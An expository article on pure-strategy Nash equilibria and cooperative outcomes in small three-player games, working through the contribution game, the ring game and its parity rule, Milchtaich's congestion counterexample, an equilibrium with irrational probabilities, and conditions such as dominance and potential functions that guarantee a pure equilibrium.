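# Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria and Cooperative Outcomes in Small Three-Player Games with Asymmetric Payoffs

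## Three-player games, pure equilibria and cooperative outcomes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing their choice alone. It is pure if no player randomizes. Three-player games are the smallest in which two players can side against another. When payoffs are asymmetric, many of these games have no pure equilibrium, and others have one that is worse for all three players than some other outcome.

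The Nash equilibrium is named after the American mathematician John Nash. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book launched game theory, had analysed games of several players through the coalitions that players might form. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) instead assumes that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. This difference matters for much of what follows, because an outcome that three players would agree on is often one that at least one of them would prefer to abandon.

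### Players, choices and payoffs

A game has a set of players, a set of choices for each, and payoffs. A *profile* is one choice by each player, written as a triple such as (pay, pay, withhold). Three players with two choices each make a 2×2×2 game, which has eight profiles. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that nobody knows the others' choices when making their own.

Payoffs are numbers that rank the profiles for one player. Osborne (2002), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, stresses that they need not represent more than this ranking. Payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 show only that the player likes the third profile best and the first least, not how strong the preferences are. The ranking is enough to find pure equilibria, but the sizes of the payoffs matter when players randomize or when someone adds one player's payoff to another's.

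The *contribution game* will serve as the running example. Each of three players either pays 1 toward a common good or withholds it. Every unit paid returns 0.6 to each player, including the payer. If all three pay, each gets 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8. If one withholds while the others pay, that player gains 1.2 and the two payers gain 0.2 each. If only one pays, that player loses 0.4 and the others gain 0.6 each. If nobody pays, everybody gets 0.

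Individual and group interests conflict in this game because 0.6 lies between one third and 1. Each unit contributed returns 1.8 to the group but only 0.6 to the contributor. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* has a four-player version in which each dollar given returns $0.50 to every player. The group gets $2 for each dollar, so it does best if all four players give their full $10, but each player loses $0.50 on every dollar they give.

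### Marking best responses

A *unilateral deviation* is a change of choice by one player while the others keep theirs. A player's *best response* is a choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when every player's choice is a best response to the other two players' choices.

To search for a pure equilibrium by hand, write the game as two tables, one for each choice of player 3. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Then star each player's best responses, comparing the two rows within a column for player 1, the two columns within a row for player 2, and the same cell across the two tables for player 3.

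**Player 3 pays**

| | Player 2 pays | Player 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 pays | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.2★, 0.2 |
| Player 1 withholds | 1.2★, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6★, 0.6★, −0.4 |

**Player 3 withholds**

| | Player 2 pays | Player 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 pays | 0.2, 0.2, 1.2★ | −0.4, 0.6★, 0.6★ |
| Player 1 withholds | 0.6★, −0.4, 0.6★ | 0★, 0★, 0★ |

A cell with three stars is a pure equilibrium, and the only one here is the cell in which nobody pays. Withholding saves a player 1 and forgoes 0.6, so it leaves that player 0.4 better off whatever the other two do. A cell with two stars is not an equilibrium because, as Osborne points out, a single player who wants to deviate is enough to rule a profile out. For example, when players 1 and 2 withhold and player 3 pays, player 3 would do better by withholding too.

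Everyone therefore gets 0 in the only equilibrium, although each player could have gotten 0.8. Osborne's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure, since both suspects would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed, but each does better by informing whatever the other does.

In some games, cooperation is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, which Osborne takes from a passage in Rousseau, a group of hunters catches a stag only if all of them pursue it, and any hunter can catch a hare instead. All hunting stag is an equilibrium because each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare. All hunting hare is also an equilibrium, even though every hunter prefers the stag equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Osborne interprets an equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players, a pattern that persists once everyone expects it. The definition does not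 specify how players reach an equilibrium, or which one they will reach when there are several.

### The best-response cube

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, draw 2×2×2 games as cubes. The eight corners are the profiles, and each of the twelve edges joins two profiles that differ in one player's choice. Each player has four parallel edges, and an arrow on each edge points toward the profile that player prefers. A corner is a pure equilibrium if all three of its arrows point toward it.

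*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) covers the general version, the preference graph, for any number of players and choices. It is also called the response graph or better-response graph. Its sinks, the points with no arrow leading out, are exactly the pure equilibria. With only two choices per player, a better response is also the best one, so the drawing for a 2×2×2 game can be called a *best-response cube*.

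When a player is indifferent between two profiles, Abbadi and colleagues draw a two-headed arrow on the edge between them. A corner still counts as a pure equilibrium if every arrow leaving it is two-headed. In practice ties seldom matter, because an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove them.

In the contribution game, stand the cube on one corner, with "all pay" at the top and "nobody pays" at the bottom. Every arrow then points down. Because the players are interchangeable, four rows cover all eight corners:

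| Who pays | Payoffs | Total | Who gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | All three |
| Two | 0.2 to each payer, 1.2 to the other | 1.6 | Both payers |
| One | −0.4 to the payer, 0.6 to each other | 0.8 | The payer |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Nobody |

The arrows do not always lead to a sink. In the two-player game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails; player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. With two players the cube becomes a square, and Biggar and Shames show that its four arrows form a cycle. The losing player always wants to switch, so there is no sink and no pure equilibrium. Some cubes also have no sink.

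The drawing does not show how much a player gains along each arrow. Biggar and Shames give a weighted version that labels each arrow with the difference in payoff.

### What Nash's theorem guarantees

Nash let players randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's choices. In a *mixed equilibrium*, at least one player randomizes, and each player maximizes their average payoff given the others' probabilities. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss fair coins, and neither can do better because heads and tails have the same average payoff against a fair coin. In any equilibrium, players put probability only on best responses, so a player who randomizes must be indifferent among the choices they play with positive probability.

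Nash's theorem states that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and choices, has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed. The proof defines an adjustment T that applies to any mixed profile. The first step is to calculate, for each player, how much each pure choice would gain over the player's current mixture, counting losses as zero. T then raises the probabilities of the choices that gain and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to 1.

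Suppose that T leaves some profile unchanged. Among the choices a player is already using, at least one earns no more than the mixture does on average, so its gain is zero. If any of that player's other choices had a positive gain, the rescaling would reduce the probability of the zero-gain choice, and T would have changed the profile. So no player has a choice with a positive gain, and the profile is an equilibrium. Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that T leaves some profile unchanged. The theorem states that any continuous map of a solid block into itself keeps at least one point fixed.

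Nash's theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. In a 2×2×2 game, a mixed profile consists of three probabilities, one per player, so it is a point in a solid cube whose eight corners are the pure profiles. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point somewhere in the cube, but not necessarily at a corner. In matching pennies, for example, both players toss fair coins in equilibrium.

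### Symmetric and asymmetric payoffs

The contribution game with equal returns is symmetric, so a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others contribute. Six numbers therefore describe the whole game, whereas an arbitrary 2×2×2 game needs twenty-four, three for each profile. The number of separate payoff comparisons, shown by the arrows, also rises from three to twelve.

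Payoffs are *asymmetric* when they depend on who the player is, so that swapping two players can change the game. Raising player 1's return from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, makes the payoffs asymmetric. If everybody pays, player 1 now ends with 1.7 and the others still end with 0.8, so the three may no longer see this as an equal bargain.

The order of play alone can have the same effect. Nash solved a simplified three-player poker game in which each player antes, holds one high or low card, and bets in turn. The deal gives no player an advantage, but in the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the first two players lose 0.147 and 0.096 on average, and the third, who acts last, wins 0.243.

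Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. If all the players are interchangeable, there is therefore an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, though that strategy may have to be mixed. A game with asymmetric payoffs need not have such an equilibrium.

### Two meanings of a cooperative outcome

A *cooperative outcome* is a profile that the players would agree on if agreements were binding. Nash described a cooperative game as one in which players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. This doesn't specify which profile the players would agree on, and there are two common ways to do so.

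One is the profile with the *largest total payoff*, which in the contribution game is "all pay", with 2.4. The other is any profile that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other profile is better for someone and worse for nobody. This is a much weaker condition, since a profile with the largest total is always Pareto efficient, but a Pareto-efficient profile need not have the largest total. In the contribution game, "all pay" is Pareto efficient, and so are the three profiles in which one player withholds, because that player would get less than 1.2 in any other profile. Profiles with one payer or none are not Pareto efficient, since all three players prefer "all pay" to them.

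Which profile has the largest total also depends on the units. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and we record player 1's in dimes, multiplying them by ten. The stars in the tables don't change, and the same four profiles are Pareto efficient. But "all pay" now totals 9.6, while the profile in which player 1 alone withholds totals 12.4. Totals are meaningful only if the units are comparable between players, as when all payoffs are money and the winners can compensate the losers. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume this in general, and suggested writing any possible transfers into the game itself.

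### Why a third player matters

A third player can change what the other two want from each other. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, works with a 2×2×2 game in which players 1 and 2 do well by matching when player 3 makes one choice, and by differing when player 3 makes the other:

| Player 3's choice | Players 1 and 2 choose | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and A | 9, 8, 12 |
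| A | B and B | 9, 8, 2 |
| B | A and B | 3, 4, 6 |
| B | B and A | 3, 4, 6 |

The other four profiles give every player a payoff of 0. All four profiles in the table are pure equilibria. There are also five mixed equilibria, for a total of nine, which is the most a game of this size can have if its equilibria are isolated points. Only (A, A, A) is Pareto efficient.

With three players, a pair can also break an agreement. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player deviating alone; as Osborne puts it, "coordinated deviations by groups of players are not contemplated". In Turocy's game, no player gains by leaving (A, B, B) alone, but players 2 and 3 double their payoffs if they switch to A together, and player 1's payoff rises from 3 to 9. In other games, a pair gains at the third player's expense. In the contribution game, deviating from "all pay" benefits a single player but not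 a pair. A player who withholds alone gains 0.4, while two who withhold together each drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

In a two-player game, Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by either player alone, and Pareto efficiency rules out joint deviations that benefit both. Together, the two conditions cover every possible group of players. A three-player game also has three possible pairs, and neither condition rules out a deviation that benefits both members of a pair while the third player's strategy stays fixed.

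## Small three-player games with no pure equilibrium

### Matching pennies with a bystander

The simplest way to build a three-player game with no pure equilibrium is to take a two-player game that has none and add a player whose choice does not affect the other two players' payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, the losing player always wants to switch. Adding a player 3 who also shows heads (H) or tails (T) doubles the number of profiles to eight, but player 1 or player 2 still wants to switch in every one.

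Player 3's payoffs make no difference. On the best-response cube, player 3's two choices are opposite faces, and four arrows form a cycle around each face. Every corner therefore has an arrow leading out along its own face, whichever way the four arrows between the faces point. Player 3's choice could even change the stakes for the other two players, and there would still be no sink as long as player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ on both faces.

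This example shows that three-player games can lack a pure equilibrium, but the conflict is entirely between two players. The next game has no pair of opponents.

### The ring game

In the *ring game*, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. A satisfied player gets 1 and an unsatisfied player gets 0. Many papers call it three-person matching pennies. *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) calls it Jordan's game, after the economist James Jordan, who wrote *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993).

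| Profile | Payoffs | Who gains by switching alone | Where the switch leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H, H) | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 | (H, H, T) |
| (H, H, T) | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 | (H, T, T) |
| (H, T, T) | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 | (T, T, T) |
| (T, T, T) | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 | (T, T, H) |
| (T, T, H) | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 | (T, H, H) |
| (T, H, H) | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 | (H, H, H) |
| (H, T, H) | 0, 0, 0 | All three | (T, T, H), (H, H, H) or (H, T, T) |
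| (T, H, T) | 0, 0, 0 | All three | (H, H, T), (T, T, T) or (T, H, H) |

In every row, at least one player wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The first six rows form a cycle. Starting from (H, H, H), player 3 switches to tails, player 2 switches to match player 3, and player 1 switches to match player 2. All three coins now show tails, so player 3 wants to switch again, and three more switches return the players to (H, H, H). The last two rows are opposite corners of the cube, and all three arrows at each corner point away from it. If players switch one at a time, they leave these corners on the first switch and never return.

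The six profiles on the cycle are also the game's cooperative outcomes, in both senses. Each has a total payoff of 2, the largest available, because no profile satisfies all three players. Each is also Pareto efficient, because the one unsatisfied player can gain only if another player loses. Only that player gains by deviating. In (H, H, H), for example, players 1 and 2 already get their highest payoff, but player 3 gains by deviating.

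In the contribution game, each player who withholds makes the group poorer. In the ring game, a deviation on the cycle leaves the total at 2 and passes the zero to another player. The three players cannot settle who gets the zero. If the payoffs were money, an equal split of the total would give each player 2/3, but player 3 could still get 1 by deviating from (H, H, H) and giving up the compensation. The other two would have to offer player 3 at least 1, half the total, to remove the incentive to deviate.

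### The mixed equilibrium of the ring game

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, so the ring game must have a mixed one. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 gets q on average from showing heads and 1 − q from showing tails, so player 1 is willing to randomize only if q = 1/2. In the same way, player 2 is willing to randomize only if player 3 shows heads half the time, and player 3 only if player 1 does. If all three toss fair coins, no player can do better by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium.

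This equilibrium is also the only one. If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads. Player 3 would then always show tails, and so would player 2, which contradicts the assumption that player 2 favours heads. The same argument rules out a bias towards heads or tails by any player.

Each player's expected payoff is 1/2, for a total of 1.5, compared with a total of 2 in each of the six efficient profiles. The total is lower because three fair coins produce (H, T, H) or (T, H, T) a quarter of the time, and everybody gets 0 in those profiles. An even lottery over the six efficient profiles would give each player 2/3. This lottery is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that if a mediator draws the profile and privately tells each player what to do, nobody gains by disobeying.

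In this game, a player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the payoffs of the player who is trying to match or mismatch them. Suppose that player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 for matching on heads. No arrow on the cube changes, so there is still no pure equilibrium. Player 1 is now indifferent when 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3. Player 2 must therefore show heads less often, even though player 2's own payoffs are unchanged. Player 1 still shows heads half the time. Player 1's expected payoff rises to 2/3, and the others' stay at 1/2.

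Players may have trouble reaching this equilibrium, since near it each player is almost indifferent and a slight bias in one coin gives the player watching it a definite best response. Fujimoto and colleagues note that under some standard models of learning, play circles around the equilibrium of two-player matching pennies but moves away from the equilibrium of the ring game. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, tested the game in the laboratory because its equilibrium is unstable under one simple theory of learning and stable under a more sophisticated one.

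### The parity rule

Suppose three players form a ring, and each cares only about the next player's action, wanting either to match it or to differ from it. This ring game has a pure equilibrium exactly when an even number of players (zero or two) want to differ.

To prove it, write heads as +1 and tails as −1, and call the three choices s₁, s₂ and s₃. The product of two choices is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. A dissatisfied player can always become satisfied by switching, so all three players are satisfied in a pure equilibrium. Then s₁s₂, s₂s₃ and s₃s₁ each equal +1 for a player who wants to match and −1 for a player who wants to differ. The product of these three numbers is s₁²s₂²s₃² = 1, so an even number of them are −1.

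Conversely, an equilibrium exists if the number of players who want to differ is even. If player 1 shows heads, the coins of players 2 and 3 can be chosen to satisfy players 1 and 2, and player 3 is then satisfied too. Turning over all three coins gives a second equilibrium.

The ring game has one player who wants to differ, so it fails the test. The version in which all three players want to differ also fails, and it is the same game with the names "heads" and "tails" swapped on player 2's coin. After the swap, player 1, who wanted to match that coin, wants to differ from it, and player 2 wants to differ from player 3. All three players now follow the same rule, but the payoffs are still asymmetric, because swapping two players changes whose coin each player wants to differ from.

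The proof works for a ring of any length. With two players, one who wants to match and one who wants to differ, the ring is matching pennies. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) uses this pair to show that a network containing both kinds of player may have no pure equilibrium.

It matters that attention runs one way around the ring, because a pure equilibrium can exist when links run in both directions. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) studies networks with two-way links, where conformists want to match their neighbours and rebels want to differ from them. One of its theorems implies that a pure equilibrium exists if at least half of every conformist's neighbours are also conformists. Two conformists and a rebel, all linked to one another, just meet this condition. In one such equilibrium, both conformists show heads and the rebel shows tails. Each conformist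 matches one neighbour and differs from the other, and would do no better by switching.

This equilibrium is fragile because the conformists are exactly indifferent. If one of them cares even slightly more about the rebel than about the other conformist, that player will always copy the rebel, and the equilibrium disappears. More generally, when each of three players gives unequal weight to the other two, each player's best response depends only on the neighbour with more weight. Tracing these dependencies from any player leads to a loop of two or three players, and the parity rule for that loop determines whether the game has a pure equilibrium.

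### Three firms and two markets

The ring game can arise even if no player cares about matching for its own sake. Fujimoto and colleagues describe three firms that choose where to sell. Buyers prefer firm A's product to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, which is possible when buyers rank the products differently. If two firms choose the same market, the preferred one gets a high payoff and the other a low one. A firm gets an intermediate payoff if it is alone in a market or if all three choose the same one.

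Suppose there are two markets and being alone pays more than a three-way contest. Each firm then prefers the market its stronger rival is not in. If firm C, which beats A, is in the east, A prefers the west whether or not B is there, because A would either be alone or beat B. The same holds for the other two firms. Because all three firms want to differ from their stronger rivals, the game fails the parity test and has no pure equilibrium. The firms can move through a six-step cycle like the one in the ring game.

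Fujimoto and colleagues prove that pure equilibria exist if and only if the payoff from a three-way contest is at least as high as the payoff from being alone in a market. If it is higher, the two profiles in which all the firms choose the same market are pure equilibria. Whether or not pure equilibria exist, it is an equilibrium for every firm to choose each market with equal probability.

### Milchtaich's congestion game

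In a congestion game, players choose among resources, and a resource's payoff falls as it is used more heavily. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) lets players value the same resource differently. One application is animals choosing between food patches. In some species, individuals that feed faster crowd a patch more, which Milchtaich represents with weights. He gives a small example of a weighted game with no pure equilibrium.

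Players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3, and choose among resources X, Y and Z. Let n be the total weight on the resource that a player chooses, including the player's own. The payoffs are:

- Z pays every player 1/n.
- Y pays player 1 the amount 1/(15n) + 1/4, and pays player 2 the amount 1/n − 3/20.
- X pays player 3 the amount 2/(3n).
- Any other choice pays −10.

The −10 leaves each player with two serious options. Z is "right" for every player, while "left" is Y for players 1 and 2 and X for player 3. Milchtaich claims that each player always wants the side opposite the preceding player's, where player 3 counts as preceding player 1. Readers can check this in the table, where each pair of numbers gives the payoffs from left and right, in that order.

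| Player choosing | Preceding player | If the remaining player is on the left | If the remaining player is on the right | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 on the left | 0.272, 1.000 | 0.317, 0.333 | Right |
| 1 | 3 on the right | 0.272, 0.250 | 0.317, 0.167 | Left |
| 2 | 1 on the left | 0.183, 0.500 | 0.183, 0.200 | Right |
| 2 | 1 on the right | 0.350, 0.333 | 0.350, 0.167 | Left |
| 3 | 2 on the left | 0.222, 0.333 | 0.222, 0.250 | Right |
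| 3 | 2 on the right | 0.222, 0.200 | 0.222, 0.167 | Left |

All three players want to differ from the player they watch, so by the parity rule there is no pure equilibrium. This is the ring game with the direction reversed and the choices renamed.

The weights produce this pattern because they make some players worse to share Z with than others. Sharing Z with player 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 1/3, which is better than going to Y, but sharing it with player 3 gives 1/4, which is worse. Player 3 will share Z with player 1 but not with player 2, who is heavier. Player 2 prefers Y to sharing Z, unless player 1 is already on Y.

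The constant 3/20 subtracted in player 2's payoff from Y could be any number between 2/15 and 1/6, but outside that range one of the comparisons in the table reverses. Within the range every preference is strict, so small changes to the payoffs do not create a pure equilibrium.

In the profile with the largest total payoff, player 1 uses resource Z, player 2 uses Y and player 3 uses X, for payoffs of 1, 0.35 and 0.222. This profile is not an equilibrium because player 3 can gain 1/36 by joining player 1 on Z, which cuts player 1's payoff from 1 to 1/4. If the payoffs were money and contracts were binding, player 1 could easily pay player 3 to stay away.

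Milchtaich shows that the counterexample requires players to differ in both their weights and their payoff functions, because a pure equilibrium exists whenever either is the same for all players. He also proves that games with only two players or only two resources always have a pure equilibrium, so the counterexample needs at least three of each.

With equal weights, best responses can still cycle. Milchtaich's second example has three players and three resources, and each player has a different favourite. A player gets 2/3 from being alone on the favourite and 1/3 from being alone on the second choice, and sharing either with one other player gives a negative payoff. From (Y, X, X), best responses can lead the players through six profiles and back to the start. The game also has two pure equilibria outside this cycle. In one, each player is alone on their favourite resource, which is the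 best outcome for all three. The cycle continues only if the players move in a particular order. At (Z, X, X), for instance, players 2 and 3 both want to leave X, and if player 3 moves first, the game immediately reaches the equilibrium that is best for everyone. In the ring game, no order of moves leads to an equilibrium.

### A game whose only equilibrium is irrational

In the ring game, the equilibrium probabilities are simple fractions, but they need not be when a player's payoff depends on both other players' actions. *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* (Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen, 2004) uses a 2×2×2 game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. The payoffs below are from the game catalog of Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, which lists the game as *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies*.

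| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs if player 3 chooses strategy 1 | Payoffs if player 3 chooses strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top and Left | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Top and Right | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bottom and Left | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Bottom and Right | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

Whatever player 3 does, player 1 (who picks Top or Bottom) wants the first or last of these four combinations, and player 2 (who picks Left or Right) wants one of the middle two. Players 1 and 2 are therefore playing a lopsided version of matching pennies, and player 3 is a bystander whose choice changes the size of their payoffs. As with the ordinary bystander, there is no pure equilibrium, but here player 3's payoff also depends on the others' choices. Player 3 gets 2 for choosing strategy 1 when they play Top and Left, and 3 for choosing strategy 2 when they play Bottom and Right.

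All three players must randomize in equilibrium. If player 1 did not randomize, player 2 would have a single best response, and player 1 would then want to switch. The same argument applies to player 2. If player 3 always chose strategy 1, the other two would be indifferent only when player 1 chose Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 chose Left with probability 1/4, and player 3 would then prefer strategy 2. If player 3 always chose strategy 2, those probabilities would have to be 3/4 and 2/3, and player 3 would then prefer strategy 1.

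Let t, l and s be the probabilities of Top, Left and strategy 1. Each player must be indifferent between their two choices, which gives three equations:

- Player 1 is indifferent when l = (2 − s)/(3 + s).
- Player 2 is indifferent when t = (3 − 2s)/(4 − s).
- Player 3 is indifferent when 2tl = 3(1 − t)(1 − l).

Substituting the first two into the third gives 2s² + 23s − 9 = 0. Its only positive solution is s = (√601 − 23)/4, or about 0.379. The other two probabilities are t ≈ 0.619 and l ≈ 0.480. All three are irrational because 601 is not a perfect square.

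The expected payoffs are about 0.84, 0.85 and 0.59, which total 2.29. Two pure profiles total 5, but both give player 2 nothing. In (Top, Left, strategy 1), for example, player 2 can switch to Right and get 2, which leaves the other two players with 0.

The square root comes from the third equation, in which player 3 cares about the probability that the other two make a particular pair of choices, which is the product of their probabilities. In a two-player game, each indifference condition involves only one opponent, so the equations are linear. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) notes that a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. The ring game's equations are also linear, because each player watches only one other.

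Equilibria with irrational probabilities appeared early in the subject. In the three-player poker game that Nash solved in 1951, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. Orzech and Rinard have since found a 2×2×2 example with payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2, in which the probabilities involve √13. They also prove that every 2×2×2 game with integer payoffs has at least one equilibrium that can be written with fractions and square roots. However, they give a four-player game whose only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula using roots of any degree can express.

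*Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) gives a three-player, two-choice game in which each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and how many of the others make each choice. In its only equilibrium, every player again uses irrational probabilities. The paper uses this example to motivate studying approximate equilibria, which can leave players very little to gain by deviating. If the players in Nau and colleagues' game round their probabilities to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.38, none of them can gain more than about 0.002.

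## Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium

The ring game has no pure equilibrium because its improving moves form a cycle. Several conditions on the payoffs guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists. Some rule out endless sequences of improving moves, and others provide a procedure for constructing an equilibrium. A game that meets none of these conditions may still have a pure equilibrium.

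### Dominant choices

In *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, Ham (2011) defines one choice as strictly dominating another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. On a best-response cube, the four parallel arrows for a player with a strictly dominant choice all point the same way. If every player has a strictly dominant choice, the profile of those choices is the only equilibrium.

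The contribution game always has a pure equilibrium, however unequal the returns. If player i's return is a_i, contributing a unit changes that player's payoff by a_i − 1 whatever the others do, so the player contributes if a_i > 1 and withholds if a_i < 1. Unequal returns need not help cooperation, though. With returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, nobody contributes, even though each unit contributed would be worth 2.1 to the group.

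One player's dominant choice can determine what every player does in equilibrium. Suppose an outsider pays player 1 a bonus of 1.5 for showing heads in the ring game. The bonus outweighs the 1 that player 1 gets for matching player 2, so player 1 always shows heads. Player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, then shows tails, and player 2 matches player 3. The profile (H, T, T) is now the only equilibrium.

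In *iterated elimination*, we remove a strictly dominated choice, look for another in the smaller game, and repeat. This keeps every equilibrium, because a strictly dominated choice is never a best response. It also adds no false ones, because a player who would gain by switching to a removed choice would gain even more by switching to the choice that dominates it.

Iterated elimination of dominated strategies can stop before only one profile remains. In a 2×2×2 game, two players with dominant choices guarantee a pure equilibrium, because the third can pick a best response to them. If only one player has a dominant choice, the other two are left with a two-player game, which may have no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

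### Potential functions

An *exact potential* is a function P that assigns a number to each profile so that when one player switches strategy, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A profile with the highest P must be a pure equilibrium, because any profitable switch would raise P further. Since every profitable switch raises P, a sequence of them can never return to an earlier profile. A 2×2×2 game has only eight profiles, so players who keep making profitable switches, one at a time, reach a pure equilibrium after at most seven.

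Robert Rosenthal found the best-known example in 1973. In his congestion games, as Milchtaich describes them, a resource's payoff depends only on how many players use it and is the same for every user. P is the sum, over all resources, of the payoffs a resource gives each user when it has one user, two users and so on up to its current number.

Suppose three drivers choose between two roads. The first road pays each user 6, 4 or 1 when it has one, two or three users, and the second pays 5, 2 or 0. With two drivers on the first road and one on the second, P is 6 + 4 + 5 = 15, its highest possible value. When a driver changes roads, the old road's sum loses its last term, which was the driver's payoff there, and the new road's sum gains a term equal to the driver's new payoff. P therefore changes by exactly the driver's gain or loss.

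*Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) reports that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if it can be written as a congestion game in which players with equal weights and common costs choose routes through a network.

The contribution game also has an exact potential P, the sum of a_i − 1 over the players who pay. With equal returns of 0.6, each extra payer lowers P by 0.4 but raises the total payoff by 0.8. A potential tracks individual incentives, so it may rank the profiles in the opposite order from the total payoff.

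Yildiz (2024) states in *Potential Games* that a game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses sum to zero around every four-step cycle in which two players take turns changing strategies and the others stay fixed. A 2×2×2 game has six such cycles to check, one around each face of the cube.

The contribution game passes, because each player's two moves around a face cancel out. The ring game fails. On the face where player 3 shows heads, start from (H, H, H) and let players 1 and 2 switch in turn until they are back at the start:

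| Move | Mover | Change in the mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (H, H, H) to (T, H, H) | Player 1 | −1 |
| (T, H, H) to (T, T, H) | Player 2 | −1 |
| (T, T, H) to (H, T, H) | Player 1 | −1 |
| (H, T, H) to (H, H, H) | Player 2 | +1 |

The sum is −2, so the ring game has no exact potential. Checking four-step cycles is enough because P can be built one move at a time. P is zero at some starting profile, and its value at any other profile is the sum of the movers' gains along a path there. Two paths to the same profile differ only in the order of the players' moves, and swapping two consecutive moves means going around a face the other way. If the gains around every face sum to zero, the order makes no difference and P is well defined.

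The test for an exact potential depends on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the existence of a pure equilibrium depends only on the directions of the arrows. A game in which two players each get 1 for matching has an exact potential. If player 1 gets 10 instead, the changes around the square are −10, +1, −10 and +1. These don't sum to zero, so the game no longer has an exact potential, although every arrow points the same way as before.

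A weaker kind of potential only has to rise whenever the mover gains. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed that such a function exists exactly when every sequence of improving moves ends. One direction is immediate. For the other, Milchtaich's 1996 paper assigns to each profile the number of profiles from which improving moves can lead to it. On a cube without ties, such a potential therefore exists exactly when the arrows form no cycle. A cube with no sink must contain a cycle, but a cube with a cycle may also have a sink.

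### Symmetric games with two choices

Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004) show in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* that every symmetric game with two choices per player has a pure equilibrium. The proof for three players is short. Call the choices A and B, and let d(k) be a player's gain from choosing A rather than B when k of the other two choose A. Because the game is symmetric, d(0), d(1) and d(2) are the same for every player.

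| Number of players choosing A | This is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|
| None | d(0) ≤ 0 |
| One | d(0) ≥ 0 and d(1) ≤ 0 |
| Two | d(1) ≥ 0 and d(2) ≤ 0 |
| Three | d(2) ≥ 0 |

If d(0) is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which nobody chooses A. If d(0) is positive and d(1) is not, there is one in which one player chooses A. If both are positive and d(2) is not, there is one in which two players do. In the only remaining case, all three are positive, and there is an equilibrium in which everybody chooses A.

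The equilibrium may treat identical players differently. Suppose A means doing a chore that only one person needs to do, so that d(0) is positive and d(1) is negative. Exactly one player does the chore in each pure equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one.

Iimura and Watanabe (2015) note that the theorem also follows from the fact that all these games have potentials. With three players, the potential P is 0 if nobody chooses A, d(0) if one player does, d(0) + d(1) if two do, and d(0) + d(1) + d(2) if all three do. A player who switches from B to A when k others have chosen A changes both their own payoff and P by d(k).

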